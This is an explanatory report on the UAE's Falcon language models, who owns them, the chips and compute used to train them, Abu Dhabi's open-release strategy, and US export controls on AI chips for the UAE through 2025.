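# Abu Dhabi's Falcon AI models, Gulf sovereign AI and US controls on chips for the UAE

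## What Falcon is, who owns it and what it takes to train

Falcon is a family of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre owned by the Abu Dhabi government, has built the models since 2023 and publishes them for anyone to download. Abu Dhabi is the largest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). TII presents Falcon as a national achievement. In TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026), Hakim Hacid, chief researcher at the institute's AI centre, cites the newest Arabic models as a sign that TII can build "sovereign AI capabilities", which roughly means a state's ability to build and run AI under its own control.

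That control depends on foreign hardware. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips. TII has used chips designed by the American company Nvidia, and the US government restricts exports of the most powerful ones. TII's ownership and the source of its chips therefore matter as much as its models.

### The owner

A 2020 Abu Dhabi law created the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), the government body that oversees the emirate's technology research. ATRC owns TII, which describes itself on its website as part of the council. ATRC's *Our Structure* lists TII as the applied research arm, beside ASPIRE, which funds and manages research programmes, and VentureOne, which turns results into licences and start-ups. Language models are a small part of TII's work. Its other centres work on cryptography, quantum technology, robotics, directed energy, propulsion and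 space, and several of those fields have military uses.

TII is legally a company, not a government department. TII (2024) gives its full name as "Technology Innovation Institute – Sole Proprietorship L.L.C." in the licences for Falcon 180B and Falcon 2 11B. In some countries a sole proprietorship has no legal existence apart from the person who runs it, but in the UAE the label marks a limited liability company with a single owner. The licences do not name that owner, but TII's and ATRC's descriptions of themselves leave little doubt that it is ATRC.

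Outsiders easily confuse TII with two other Abu Dhabi institutions that build language models, but neither of them developed Falcon. G42 is a state-linked AI company that is central to most chip deals between the UAE and the United States. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) is a research university. G42 and MBZUAI worked together on Jais, a 2023 model for Arabic and English, and K2 Think, a 2025 reasoning model.

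The distinction matters under US export controls. An export licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send a controlled item to a named recipient abroad. A licence for exports to G42 does not by itself allow anyone to ship chips to TII.

### The models

A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A model's size is its number of parameters. The text it learns from is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form.

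Falcon is more exactly described as "open-weight" than as "open source", the term TII uses. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, whether or not the data and code behind them are public. TII's licence for Falcon 180B defines training datasets and software code as "Source" form and a trained model as "Object" form, and TII released Falcon 180B in object form only. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes RefinedWeb, a filtered web dataset of 5 trillion tokens, of which TII separately published 600 billion. The later Falcon-H1 34B has a licence of TII's own, according to the *Falcon* entry in the OSAI Index, a catalogue that rates how open AI models are. One of the catalogue's tests is whether licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, cover the whole project, including data and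 training code.

| Release | Date | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B and 40B | 2023 | 7 billion; 40 billion | 1.5 trillion; 1 trillion |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion |
| Falcon 2 | May 2024 | 11 billion | 5.5 trillion |
| Falcon Mamba | 2024 | 7.3 billion | 5.8 trillion |
| Falcon 3 | End of 2024 | 1, 3, 7 and 10 billion | 14 trillion |
| Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | 0.5 to 34 billion | 2.5 to 18 trillion |
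| Falcon-H1R | January 2026 | 7.6 billion | Further training of Falcon-H1 7B |
| Falcon-H1 Arabic | January 2026 | 3, 7 and 34 billion | Uses the Falcon-H1 design |

Most of these figures come from TII's technical papers. *Falcon Mamba* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2024) is the source for Falcon Mamba, and *Falcon-H1* (Zuo, Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues, 2025) is the source for the H1 series. The token counts for Falcon 2 and Falcon 3 come from a weaker source, Capacity's press interview with Hacid, *Inside Falcon*, which gives one number for each generation. The sizes of the Arabic models come from TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic*, and the dates from 2025 onwards come from the release posts on TII's Falcon blog.

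The sizes of the Falcon models reflect a change in TII's aim. TII wanted Falcon 180B to be among the best models in the world. Almazrouei and colleagues ranked it in the top three, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large, and reported that it reached 99.5% of PaLM-2 Large's average score on a shared set of language tasks. Those were TII's own tests, and the model trailed clearly on two of them. It was also awkward to use, because just running it typically took a machine with eight high-end Nvidia chips.

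After that, TII turned to smaller models. Hacid told Capacity that "not everyone has access to high-end GPUs" (the type of chip in question), and that the institute wanted models for laptops, robots and other devices outside data centres. Some laptops can run Falcon 3 offline. The comparisons had also changed by 2025, when the *Falcon-H1* paper measured its 34-billion-parameter flagship against other downloadable models, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The flagship beat several models twice its size on science questions but lost to some of them on mathematics.

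The H1 design saves computation. Most language models rely on attention, which compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Falcon-H1 runs attention alongside a state-space component, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. On very long texts, the flagship model generated output up to eight times as fast as a Qwen model of similar size, though the Qwen model was slightly faster on short texts.

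### Whose chips

A laboratory can buy its chips or rent them. If it buys them, a supplier delivers them to a data centre it chooses, once any required US export licence has been granted. If it rents them, a cloud company owns, houses and maintains the chips, while the laboratory sends its programs and data over a network and pays for the time it uses. Cloud access lasts only as long as the company is willing and legally able to provide it.

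At TII, Almazrouei and colleagues trained the 2023 models on chips rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business of the American company Amazon. Falcon 7B and 40B each took 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and Falcon 180B took up to 4,096. The team rented because it judged dedicated supercomputers too expensive, and it accepted slower connections between chips, at 50 gigabits per second each, compared with 200 in the best installations. It also chose the version of the A100 with less memory, which was cheaper and easier to get, and wrote its own training software to work around these limits.

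The same paper shows how little a tenant knows about the machines it rents. AWS did not disclose how it had wired the computers together, so the team measured the connection speed between every pair and inferred the layout. Whenever a run restarted, AWS supplied a fresh, anonymous selection of computers, so the team could not keep a record of which ones had failed before. The team tested them for faulty chips at each start.

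The team does not name the country where the cluster was located, but says the chips had to be in one data centre, on a shared network backbone, because spreading them more widely proved unreliable. Who owned the chips matters at least as much for control as where they were. Amazon owned them regardless of location, and TII could train one of the largest openly documented models of its day without taking delivery of any.

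Fewer details are public about how later models were trained. Zuo and colleagues used 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the generation after the A100, for most of Falcon Mamba's training. *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports the same number for the first stage of training a reasoning model. When Amazon (2025) announced a wider partnership with TII, it described the Falcon models as "trained on AWS infrastructure". This is marketing copy that lists no models and gives no location, so it is evidence that TII kept renting from Amazon after 2023, but not that TII trained every model there.

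### How much computation

Chip counts alone say little about the scale of a training run, since a few chips can work for a long time. A better measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. The standard estimate is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For Falcon 180B, which was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^24 operations.

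Almazrouei and colleagues give a figure of 43,500 petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a million billion operations per second, kept up for a day, so their total is also about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. This agreement is weak evidence that the total is right, because their figures for Falcon 7B and 40B match the formula just as closely, which suggests that they also used the formula instead of measuring the operations.

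| Model | Estimated training compute | Share of Falcon 180B |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 3.8 × 10^24 | 100% |
| Falcon 2 11B (2024) | 3.6 × 10^23 | 10% |
| Falcon Mamba 7B (2024) | 2.5 × 10^23 | 7% |
| Falcon 3 7B (2024) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 16% |
| Falcon-H1 34B (2025) | 3.6 × 10^24 | 96% |

The Falcon 3 estimate assumes that the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on all 14 trillion tokens. This assumption matters little, because even the 10-billion-parameter version, trained on the same number of tokens, would have used less than a quarter of Falcon 180B's compute. The 4% gap between Falcon 180B and the H1 flagship also means little, because *Falcon-H1* gives the token count only as roughly 18 trillion, and the formula leaves out some of the computation in the attention and state-space components.

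TII's largest training runs shrank by a factor of six or more in 2024, then returned to about their 2023 size in 2025. Total training compute for whole model families was also similar, at about 4.1 × 10^24 operations for the three 2023 models and 4.3 × 10^24 for the six Falcon-H1 models.

TII did change how it used the computation. Falcon 180B was trained on about 19 tokens per parameter, and the H1 flagship on more than 500. Training a small model for longer takes extra computation once, but each use of the model then takes less computation than a larger model would, which fits the aim Hacid described. It is unclear from these figures whether TII would also have trained a larger model with more chips.

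Falcon 180B probably still took more computation to train than any other Falcon model, even after the January 2026 releases. Chaabane and colleagues started from the finished Falcon-H1 7B and trained it further on three passes through 3.1 million examples, many of them long worked solutions generated by a teacher model. With examples capped at about 36,000 tokens, this stage took at most 1.5 × 10^22 operations, under 3% of the computation used to train the base model. Those figures exclude the reinforcement learning that followed, in which the model practised on problems and was rewarded for correct answers. The resulting model scored 83% on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 14% for TII's earlier chat version of the same base model. The largest Falcon-H1 Arabic model would have needed nearly 19 trillion tokens of training to exceed Falcon 180B's training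 computation, more than the flagship H1 model received.

Even with flat compute, training takes many chips. At full speed, 4,096 A100s would take about 34 days to complete a run the size of Falcon 180B. An H100 is roughly three times as fast, but 256 of them would take over five months at full speed to train the H1 flagship. Large runs commonly reach about 40% of full speed, at which training would take more than a year. TII almost certainly used a much bigger cluster for that model than the 256 chips it reported for the smaller ones.

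## How giving Falcon away is meant to bring influence and independence

Abu Dhabi spent millions of dollars training Falcon, and anyone can download the models for free. In return, the government hopes to gain sovereign AI and soft power, which is influence gained through attraction and reputation rather than force or payment. Soft power requires people abroad to notice Falcon and preferably use it, whereas sovereignty requires only that TII can build and run the models itself. Falcon could therefore do well on one and badly on the other.

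### From a free model to a reputation

Faisal Al Bannai, ATRC's secretary general, decided to publish Falcon. According to TIME's *Faisal Al Bannai* (2024), he reasoned that if the 2023 models were as good as internal tests suggested, releasing them for free would raise the UAE's credibility and attract talent. Billy Perrigo, reporting from Dubai for the same magazine, wrote that Al Bannai thought the gain in reputation would be the only return the government needed.

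The argument is that when the state pays for a strong model and gives it away, developers are encouraged to try it and see that Abu Dhabi can train models. TII would then find it easier to hire researchers and to find companies and governments that want to work with it, which should help it build the next model.

The early steps worked. Philipp Schmid is a researcher at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. He told Perrigo that the UAE had not been well known for training models, and that this changed "by more or less the next day". A team of 25 had done the work.

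Evidence for the later steps is thinner. Hakim Hacid of TII was still arguing for openness in November 2026, when he told the state news agency that publishing models, tests and research builds trust and attracts talent. Al Bayan's *Emirati research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026), which carried his remarks in Arabic, has no hiring figures. Hacid also pointed to a joint laboratory with Nvidia for AI and robotics. But Nvidia profits from TII's demand for chips and Amazon profits from renting them out, so both had reasons to cooperate regardless of Falcon's reputation.

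In 2024 ATRC and TII announced the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit for open-source AI, with a pledge of $300 million. That is far more than the "millions" TIME gave as the cost of the 2023 models. Abu Dhabi evidently saw open release as a lasting policy, though the pledge doesn't show how much was actually spent.

Free release can earn Abu Dhabi goodwill, and perhaps contracts to adapt or run the models, but it gives little leverage over the countries that use them. Once a foreign ministry has copied the weights, TII cannot switch them off or raise the price, as a company selling access to a closed model could. That is part of the appeal. Al Bannai told TIME that countries need an alternative to "proprietary AI from the large players".

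### Licences and openness

TII's licences have sometimes worked against the plan. When it released Falcon 40B in May 2023, it asked commercial users for royalties. Within days it dropped the royalties and adopted Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. Royalties would probably have put off the developers whose attention Abu Dhabi wanted.

TII released Falcon 180B under more restrictive terms. Companies could use the model commercially, but they needed separate permission to offer it to others as a hosted service. This restriction mattered much more than it would have for a small model, because Falcon 180B needed so much hardware that most developers could have used it only through a hosting company.

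The OSAI Index describes the licence for Falcon-H1 34B as "not an open license". The index's 2025 entry confirms that the weights are available and that TII documented the model and its hardware well. The reviewers found no training code, no peer-reviewed paper and only a small sample of the training data. They based the finding about training data on a description of the 2023 models, so it may not be accurate for Falcon-H1.

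Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave the small reasoning model Falcon-H1R 44 points on an openness index. According to Aigazine, that put it ahead of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and behind one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Missing code and data matter little to a company that only wants to run a model, but they matter more for TII's standing among researchers, who cannot repeat its work without them.

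### Who uses Falcon

TIME reported in 2024 that Serbia, Uzbekistan and the Brazilian state of São Paulo had signed deals with the UAE to use Falcon. These deals are the best evidence of the UAE gaining influence abroad, but TIME did not describe any service that the three had built.

More specific examples of Falcon's use come from within the UAE. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement announced that TAMM, the emirate's platform for government services, would pilot Falcon models through AI71, an ATRC company. TIME also reported that the UAE's healthcare system was introducing a version of Falcon. Domestic use supports the argument for sovereignty more than the one for soft power.

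Download counts give a rough idea of developers' interest, although one user or automated system can download a model many times. A snapshot of TII's Hugging Face account shows about 20,300 downloads of Falcon Mamba 7B and 13,900 of its chat version, two of the more than 100 models TII has published. A better measure would be the number of new models that outsiders have built on Falcon, since adapting a model takes more commitment than downloading it. TII's Arabic models are adaptations of this kind, but they wouldn't count because TII made them itself.

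In 2023 Falcon led Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models. By spring 2025 it was outside the top 500 and had far fewer users than Meta's models, according to Gulf News' *UAE's Falcon Arabic AI model to outcompete Middle East rivals*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. The rank exaggerates the decline because many entries were modified versions of the same few models, though developers were mostly modifying other laboratories' models.

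Falcon-H1R scored 16 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. TII cites this as a strong result for a model with fewer than 12 billion parameters. Opper's page *Falcon-H1R-7B*, which uses Artificial Analysis's data, ranks it 351st of 524 models of all sizes. The page lists a score of 80% on the AIME mathematics competition, close to TII's own figure, but only 2% on a hard test of carrying out tasks on a computer.

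### Chinese models and K2 Horizon

The best open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese. On 3 December, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on another Artificial Analysis index, and the best public closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that closed models had reached Kimi's level only 93 days earlier.

The order is slightly different when users vote. The older Kimi K3 ranked 22nd in late November on Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 29th and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 ranked 30th, according to IT Home's *Weekly AI model rankings* (2026).

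Falcon is not in this competition. Al Bannai told TIME in 2024 that he was working on a larger model for text and other media that would rival OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the main releases since then have been smaller models. The Chinese releases also weaken his original argument, because they are free too. A foreign government choosing on general ability alone would pick a Chinese model. Falcon might still appeal to a government that distrusts both Chinese and American suppliers, or that needs Arabic.

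Abu Dhabi's strongest open models now come from MBZUAI, the university that helped build Jais. In September 2026 its Institute of Foundation Models released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion parameters. Eric Xing, the institute's founder, told Reuters he wanted to set "a reference point for what a truly open model release can look like" (*Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026).

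The K2-Horizon release includes much more than Falcon's. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the institute's K2 Team lists 21.6 terabytes of training data, the code, and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. The models are under the Apache 2.0 licence. A day after the release, Cornelißen (2026) confirmed the licence in *K2 Horizon* but could not open the main training datasets. By November, the K2 Team listed the pre-training data as public.

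K2 Horizon also competes with the Chinese models on quality. In the team's own tests against four other open-weight models, including China's GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3, its flagship came first or second on most tests of coding and multi-step tasks but did worse on expert-level science. Artificial Analysis gave the flagship 47 on its Intelligence Index, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). That score can't be compared with Falcon-H1R's 16 because the index changes between versions. Opper lists Falcon-H1R at 7.8 on another version.

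The flagship did not take an unusual amount of computation. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only some of its parameters, about 23.6 billion, work on each token. The estimate of training compute uses that smaller number:

6 × 23.6 billion × 17 trillion tokens ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 operations

This is less than two thirds of the estimate for Falcon 180B, though it leaves out the later reinforcement learning and the generation of about 10 trillion tokens of artificial training text. The K2 Horizon family took roughly twice as much computation as the six Falcon-H1 models. Still, an Abu Dhabi institution trained a competitive model with a smaller main run than TII's in 2023, so the size of TII's largest runs cannot by itself explain why Falcon trails.

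The UAE's reputation may not depend on which institution publishes the best model, but this matters more for ATRC, which has to justify paying for Falcon.

### What Falcon puts under Emirati control

Whether Falcon is sovereign depends on which parts of an AI system have to be in Emirati hands. Falcon gives the UAE much more control over some than others:

| Layer | Falcon's position | Emirati control |
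|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs them and the US restricts exports | Very little |
| Cloud | TII rented from Amazon to train the 2023 models | Little in the documented cases |
| Data | TII filters public web text and gathers Emirati material | Substantial |
| Model | TII designs the models and holds the weights | Nearly complete once training ends |
| Language | TII builds models for Arabic and the Emirati dialect | Strong |
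| Staff | TII employs an international team and trains local researchers | Partial |

Falcon gained Arabic two years after Jais had offered it. In May 2025, Al Bannai said he was "proud to finally bring Arabic to Falcon", as quoted in The New Arab's *UAE unveils new Arabic-language AI model, expands Falcon project*. To make the first Arabic version, TII's researchers trained an existing model, Falcon 3 7B, further on text originally written in Arabic rather than translated into it. *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic* (2025) explains that this approach suits organisations with limited budgets because they do not have to train a new model from scratch.

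The next version, Falcon-H1 Arabic, ranked first on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, ahead of Meta's Llama-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-72B, according to TII's *UAE-built Arabic AI model outperforms systems twice its size*. Its largest model scored 75.36%, Madhyamam reported. TII ran the tests itself, using different software from the leaderboard's, but says this typically changes scores by less than a point. A bigger limitation is that Meta and Alibaba released their models of those sizes in 2024 or earlier, so the result does not show that Falcon beats the best current models at Arabic.

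Falcon-Emirati, which TII launched in October 2026, is the clearest example of a model that foreign companies have little reason to build. Hacid told the state news agency that a model could recognise words in the Emirati dialect without capturing what the speaker meant. TII built it by training the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 Arabic further on Emirati content, standard Arabic texts about Emirati culture, and artificial text based on resources for the dialect.

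The model scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of everyday Emirati speech, figurative expressions, heritage and poetry. It beat every open model in the comparison, according to Al Bayan's *TII launches "Falcon-Emirati" and Arabic AI models* (2026). The comparison did not include closed models such as OpenAI's, so it does not show whether a government office would get better answers by buying a foreign service.

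TII launched a speech recognition model and a document reader at the same time. Hacid hopes such models will together let people deal with government offices in their own dialect, by voice or in writing. Al Bannai said that having these capabilities in the UAE gives the country real freedom to develop them and set its own priorities.

Other Emirati institutions besides TII work on Arabic, so the UAE's control of Arabic AI does not rest on Falcon alone. MBZUAI and the Abu Dhabi company Inception42 launched Jais 3 the same month, Arafa (2026) reports in *Talking your language*.

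### Can a model built on American chips be sovereign?

One objection to the claim of independence is that TII trained Falcon on chips that Nvidia designed and, for the 2023 models, Amazon owned. If either company stopped supplying TII, by choice or on Washington's orders, TII might be unable to train a successor. The government is not trying to escape this dependence. In the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador in Washington, says that the UAE is "all in on American tech" and is "not hedging". Even the large data centres planned in the UAE involve American companies. According to Tech Policy Press, G42 is to build one of them, Stargate UAE, in partnership with OpenAI, and Oracle and Nvidia are also taking part.

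One reply is that Falcon's dependence mostly ends with training. TII keeps the finished weights, and an Emirati hospital or ministry can run them on computers it already has, without a foreign company's permission. A supplier of closed models could cut off their access overnight. Small models make local use easier because they need less hardware. This is a good argument for existing models, but it does not remove the dependence for the next large training run.

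The reply is also a weaker argument for Falcon than it seems, because the UAE could get the same control by downloading Kimi, which is more capable. Falcon contributes to independence mainly through a local team that knows how to train and adapt models and a collection of Emirati text, neither of which the UAE could download. Hacid makes a similar point when he says that knowledge transfer includes preparing researchers to lead their own work. But expertise is easier to lose than model weights, particularly when the team was recruited from abroad.

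### Does Falcon depend on loose limits on personal data?

Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), a law professor writing for Project Syndicate, argues that authoritarian government has helped AI companies in the UAE and China because it lets them train on vast amounts of personal data. If she is right, the success of Falcon, her opening example, is weak evidence of the quality of Emirati research.

TII's disclosures about the early models do not fit this explanation well. More than 80% of their training data came from RefinedWeb, which TII drew from a public web archive. Web pages contain personal information too, but laboratories in democracies train on the same archive. The known training material for Falcon-Emirati concerns language and culture, and TII has not reported using hospital or government records for it.

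Zhang's concern applies better to what Al Bannai planned next. Al Bannai told TIME that part of the UAE's advantage in AI was its readiness to train models on private data, including hospital records. "The real jewel is in the private data," he said. He planned to use that data in closed models that the UAE would build for governments and companies. Such models might give Abu Dhabi more control over its own AI, but it could not safely publish their weights, because people who download a model can sometimes recover parts of its training data.

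## Why Washington feared chips in the UAE would help China, and what it agreed to by 2025

US limits on chips for the UAE grew out of limits on chips for China. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. When it widened the rules a year later, it explained that China could use the chips to train AI models that would improve its weapons and surveillance systems (BIS, 2023). The restrictions would achieve much less if Chinese organisations could get the same computing power in a third country.

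Washington feared that chips in the UAE would help China because the UAE had the money to buy them in bulk, the energy to run them and close relations with Beijing. China is its largest trading partner, and the two countries' air forces trained together in Xinjiang in July 2024, according to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A few months later, the Biden administration named the UAE a "major defense partner" of the United States.

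Chips in the UAE could help China in three ways. A buyer could resell them to China. A Chinese company could rent time on them, just as TII rented time on Amazon's, without any hardware leaving the data centre. Or a spy could copy the weights of an American model stored there, which would save China the cost of training its own. Resale and forbidden rental both count as diversion, but rental is harder to detect because inspectors cannot find it by counting chips. They have to know who the customers really are and what they are running.

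### The evidence about G42

Most of the suspicion fell on G42, the company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that US officials had pressed G42 to drop its Chinese partners. One was Huawei, a telecoms company under US sanctions, which had provided G42's technology infrastructure, according to Fortune (2023).

Within weeks, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told the Commerce Department in a 2024 letter that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He asked the department to consider adding G42 and 13 affiliates to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it.

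Much of the letter concerned G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. He had held senior posts at Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati spyware developer DarkMatter, and was executive director of a Pegasus subsidiary in Beijing. The Washington Institute adds that he had arranged a deal between Pegasus and Huawei shortly before G42's founding. Gallagher also objected to G42's relationship with BGI, a Chinese genetics company with subsidiaries already on the Entity List. These ties gave G42 the opportunity to pass on American technology, but Gallagher did not identify a case of it diverting chips.

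A more serious allegation became public in October 2025. According to Middle East Eye, the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. FDD (2025), a think tank that opposes the Gulf chip sales, says the technology included components for the missiles' targeting and flight systems.

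The public evidence comes from unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether G42 knew of any military use. It is also unclear whose technology it was, since only Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* calls it American. Still, if the report is right, US intelligence had this information a year before BIS extended its chip controls to the UAE.

### G42's reply and the data centre tour

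G42 responded by choosing to work with the United States over China. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times in December 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported. A G42 representative later told the CSIS researchers that the company had sold its stakes in three Chinese technology firms, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. G42 also said it was scrapping Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another representative admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment.

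Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. CSIS concluded that this looked more like a reorganisation than a divestment.

The rest of the Emirati technology industry did not follow G42. The state-owned telecoms company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 covering data centres and other infrastructure. As of 2021, e& owned 40% of Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. One senior Emirati strategist told the CSIS researchers that a complete break with China was "anathema" to the country's policymakers. Officials instead offered a separation limited to AI and other sensitive technology.

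The researchers also toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 said it had adopted more than 100 security controls from a US government standard, in addition to the conditions of its export licences. The researchers found this plausible and consistent with normal commercial practice, but could not fully verify it. They also doubted that commercial security would be enough, since companies usually design it to stop criminals rather than a foreign state. The same doubt would apply to many data centres in the United States.

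The UAE government paid for some of the delegates' travel and accommodation, though CSIS says the government did not fund the research or influence the text. A bigger limitation is that a tour reveals little about who is using the chips remotely.

### No similar charge against TII

No good source appears to make the same charge against TII, which is not on Gallagher's list of G42 affiliates. *MBZUAI Partners With US Tech, Collaborates With PLA Scientists* (Yu, 2024) makes a related case against MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university behind K2 Horizon. MBZUAI researchers had worked with scientists at Chinese military universities, and the university had Nvidia A100 chips. TII appears only in an appendix, as a partner on two papers involving MBZUAI and the Harbin Institute of Technology, which has close military ties. Yu lists both papers as having no Chinese funding, and Microsoft was a partner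 on one of them.

CSIS had a different worry about Falcon, which was that with enough American chips and talent, Emirati models might one day become serious competitors controlled by an undemocratic government with strong links to China. This was a distant prospect in 2024, when technology professionals in the UAE told its researchers they used American models because the Emirati ones were not good enough.

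Washington therefore suspected G42 and the UAE as a country, not TII, of helping China. But the first US rule applied to the whole country, so it affected TII too.

### Licences, Microsoft and a cap: 2023 to January 2025

BIS published that rule in October 2023, and it took effect in November, two months after TII released Falcon 180B. Exporters now needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a much longer list of countries. BIS chose countries with a heightened risk of diversion to China, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*. The UAE was on the list because it belonged to Country Group D:4 and to neither of the two groups that BIS exempted.

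BIS said it would normally approve licences for countries such as the UAE, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. But approvals came slowly. Emirati officials told CSIS that they accepted the reasons for the controls but resented how the US classified their country. One objected to being "grouped with our crazy neighbors", since the UAE's group, D:4, also included Yemen and Pakistan.

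Microsoft offered a way to get chips into the country under American supervision. In April 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a seat on the board. The two companies also signed a binding security agreement, with advice from both governments. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, describes the main terms, although the companies have not published the text:

- G42 must obey US export controls and check its customers' identities, so as to exclude Chinese organisations.
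- A joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to review compliance.
- Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts.

The terms did not require G42 to remove Huawei equipment. Chavez describes the removal as voluntary, though G42 was under obvious American pressure.

The agreement appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centres, so G42 could run other projects outside its terms. The US government took a similar approach in September 2024, when it approved advanced chips for a facility in the UAE that Microsoft would operate. By then, G42 and Khazna were building three data centres for Microsoft, with room for nearly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in total.

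The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, the month it left office. The rule controlled some model weights and divided the world into three tiers. Countries in the top tier could buy unlimited chips; those in the middle tier, including the UAE, faced a cap; and those in the bottom tier could buy none.

The limits were looser for American companies. Microsoft could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres around the world, whereas an Emirati company needed one specific to its country, with a tighter cap, so the rule would have steered chips in the UAE towards American operators. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had supported the plan in advance. Their *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines Against Doing Business* (2025) asked for strict limits on companies that did business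 with organisations linked to the party.

### Trump's agreements with the UAE in 2025

The Trump administration rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, just before the president visited the Gulf. This removed the cap, but the 2023 licence requirement stayed in force. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) notes that the US government still had to approve every sale of advanced chips to the UAE.

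Two days later the countries announced the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership framework and a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and American companies would help operate. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion". The two governments would work together to check customers' identities, and would reserve the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. The announcement did not describe how they would enforce these commitments.

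It also gave no number of chips. The press reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE. Chavez expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and staff and to give US officials the right to inspect the sites. But when he wrote in October 2025, the governments were still negotiating the security conditions. Stargate UAE, the first part of the campus, had no equivalent of the agreement between Microsoft and G42.

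The first approval for G42 itself was much smaller. On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised the company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips. Humain, a Saudi state company, received a separate approval for the same number (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) called the decision a milestone and said the UAE and the US were setting a new "Gold Standard" for security.

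The 35,000 approved chips are more than eight times as many as TII used for Falcon 180B, and each is far faster. They would still cover only a small part of Stargate UAE's planned gigawatt. The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000 chips, which puts the share at 7%. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre, which puts it at 10%.

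Few of the chips may have arrived by mid-2026. Just Security reports that only a "first batch", of undisclosed size, had reached G42 before July, when Washington lifted the licence requirement. That excludes chips Microsoft had permission to operate in the UAE.

### The dispute over selling chips to the Gulf

Supporters of the sales argue that Gulf states will build data centres with or without American help, and that Washington should want them to run on American technology. Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser under Biden, called Microsoft's investment in G42 a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei, Fortune (2024) reported. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, writing after the November approval, argued that leadership in AI depends on the total computing power available, so the United States should add to its own by building with partners abroad.

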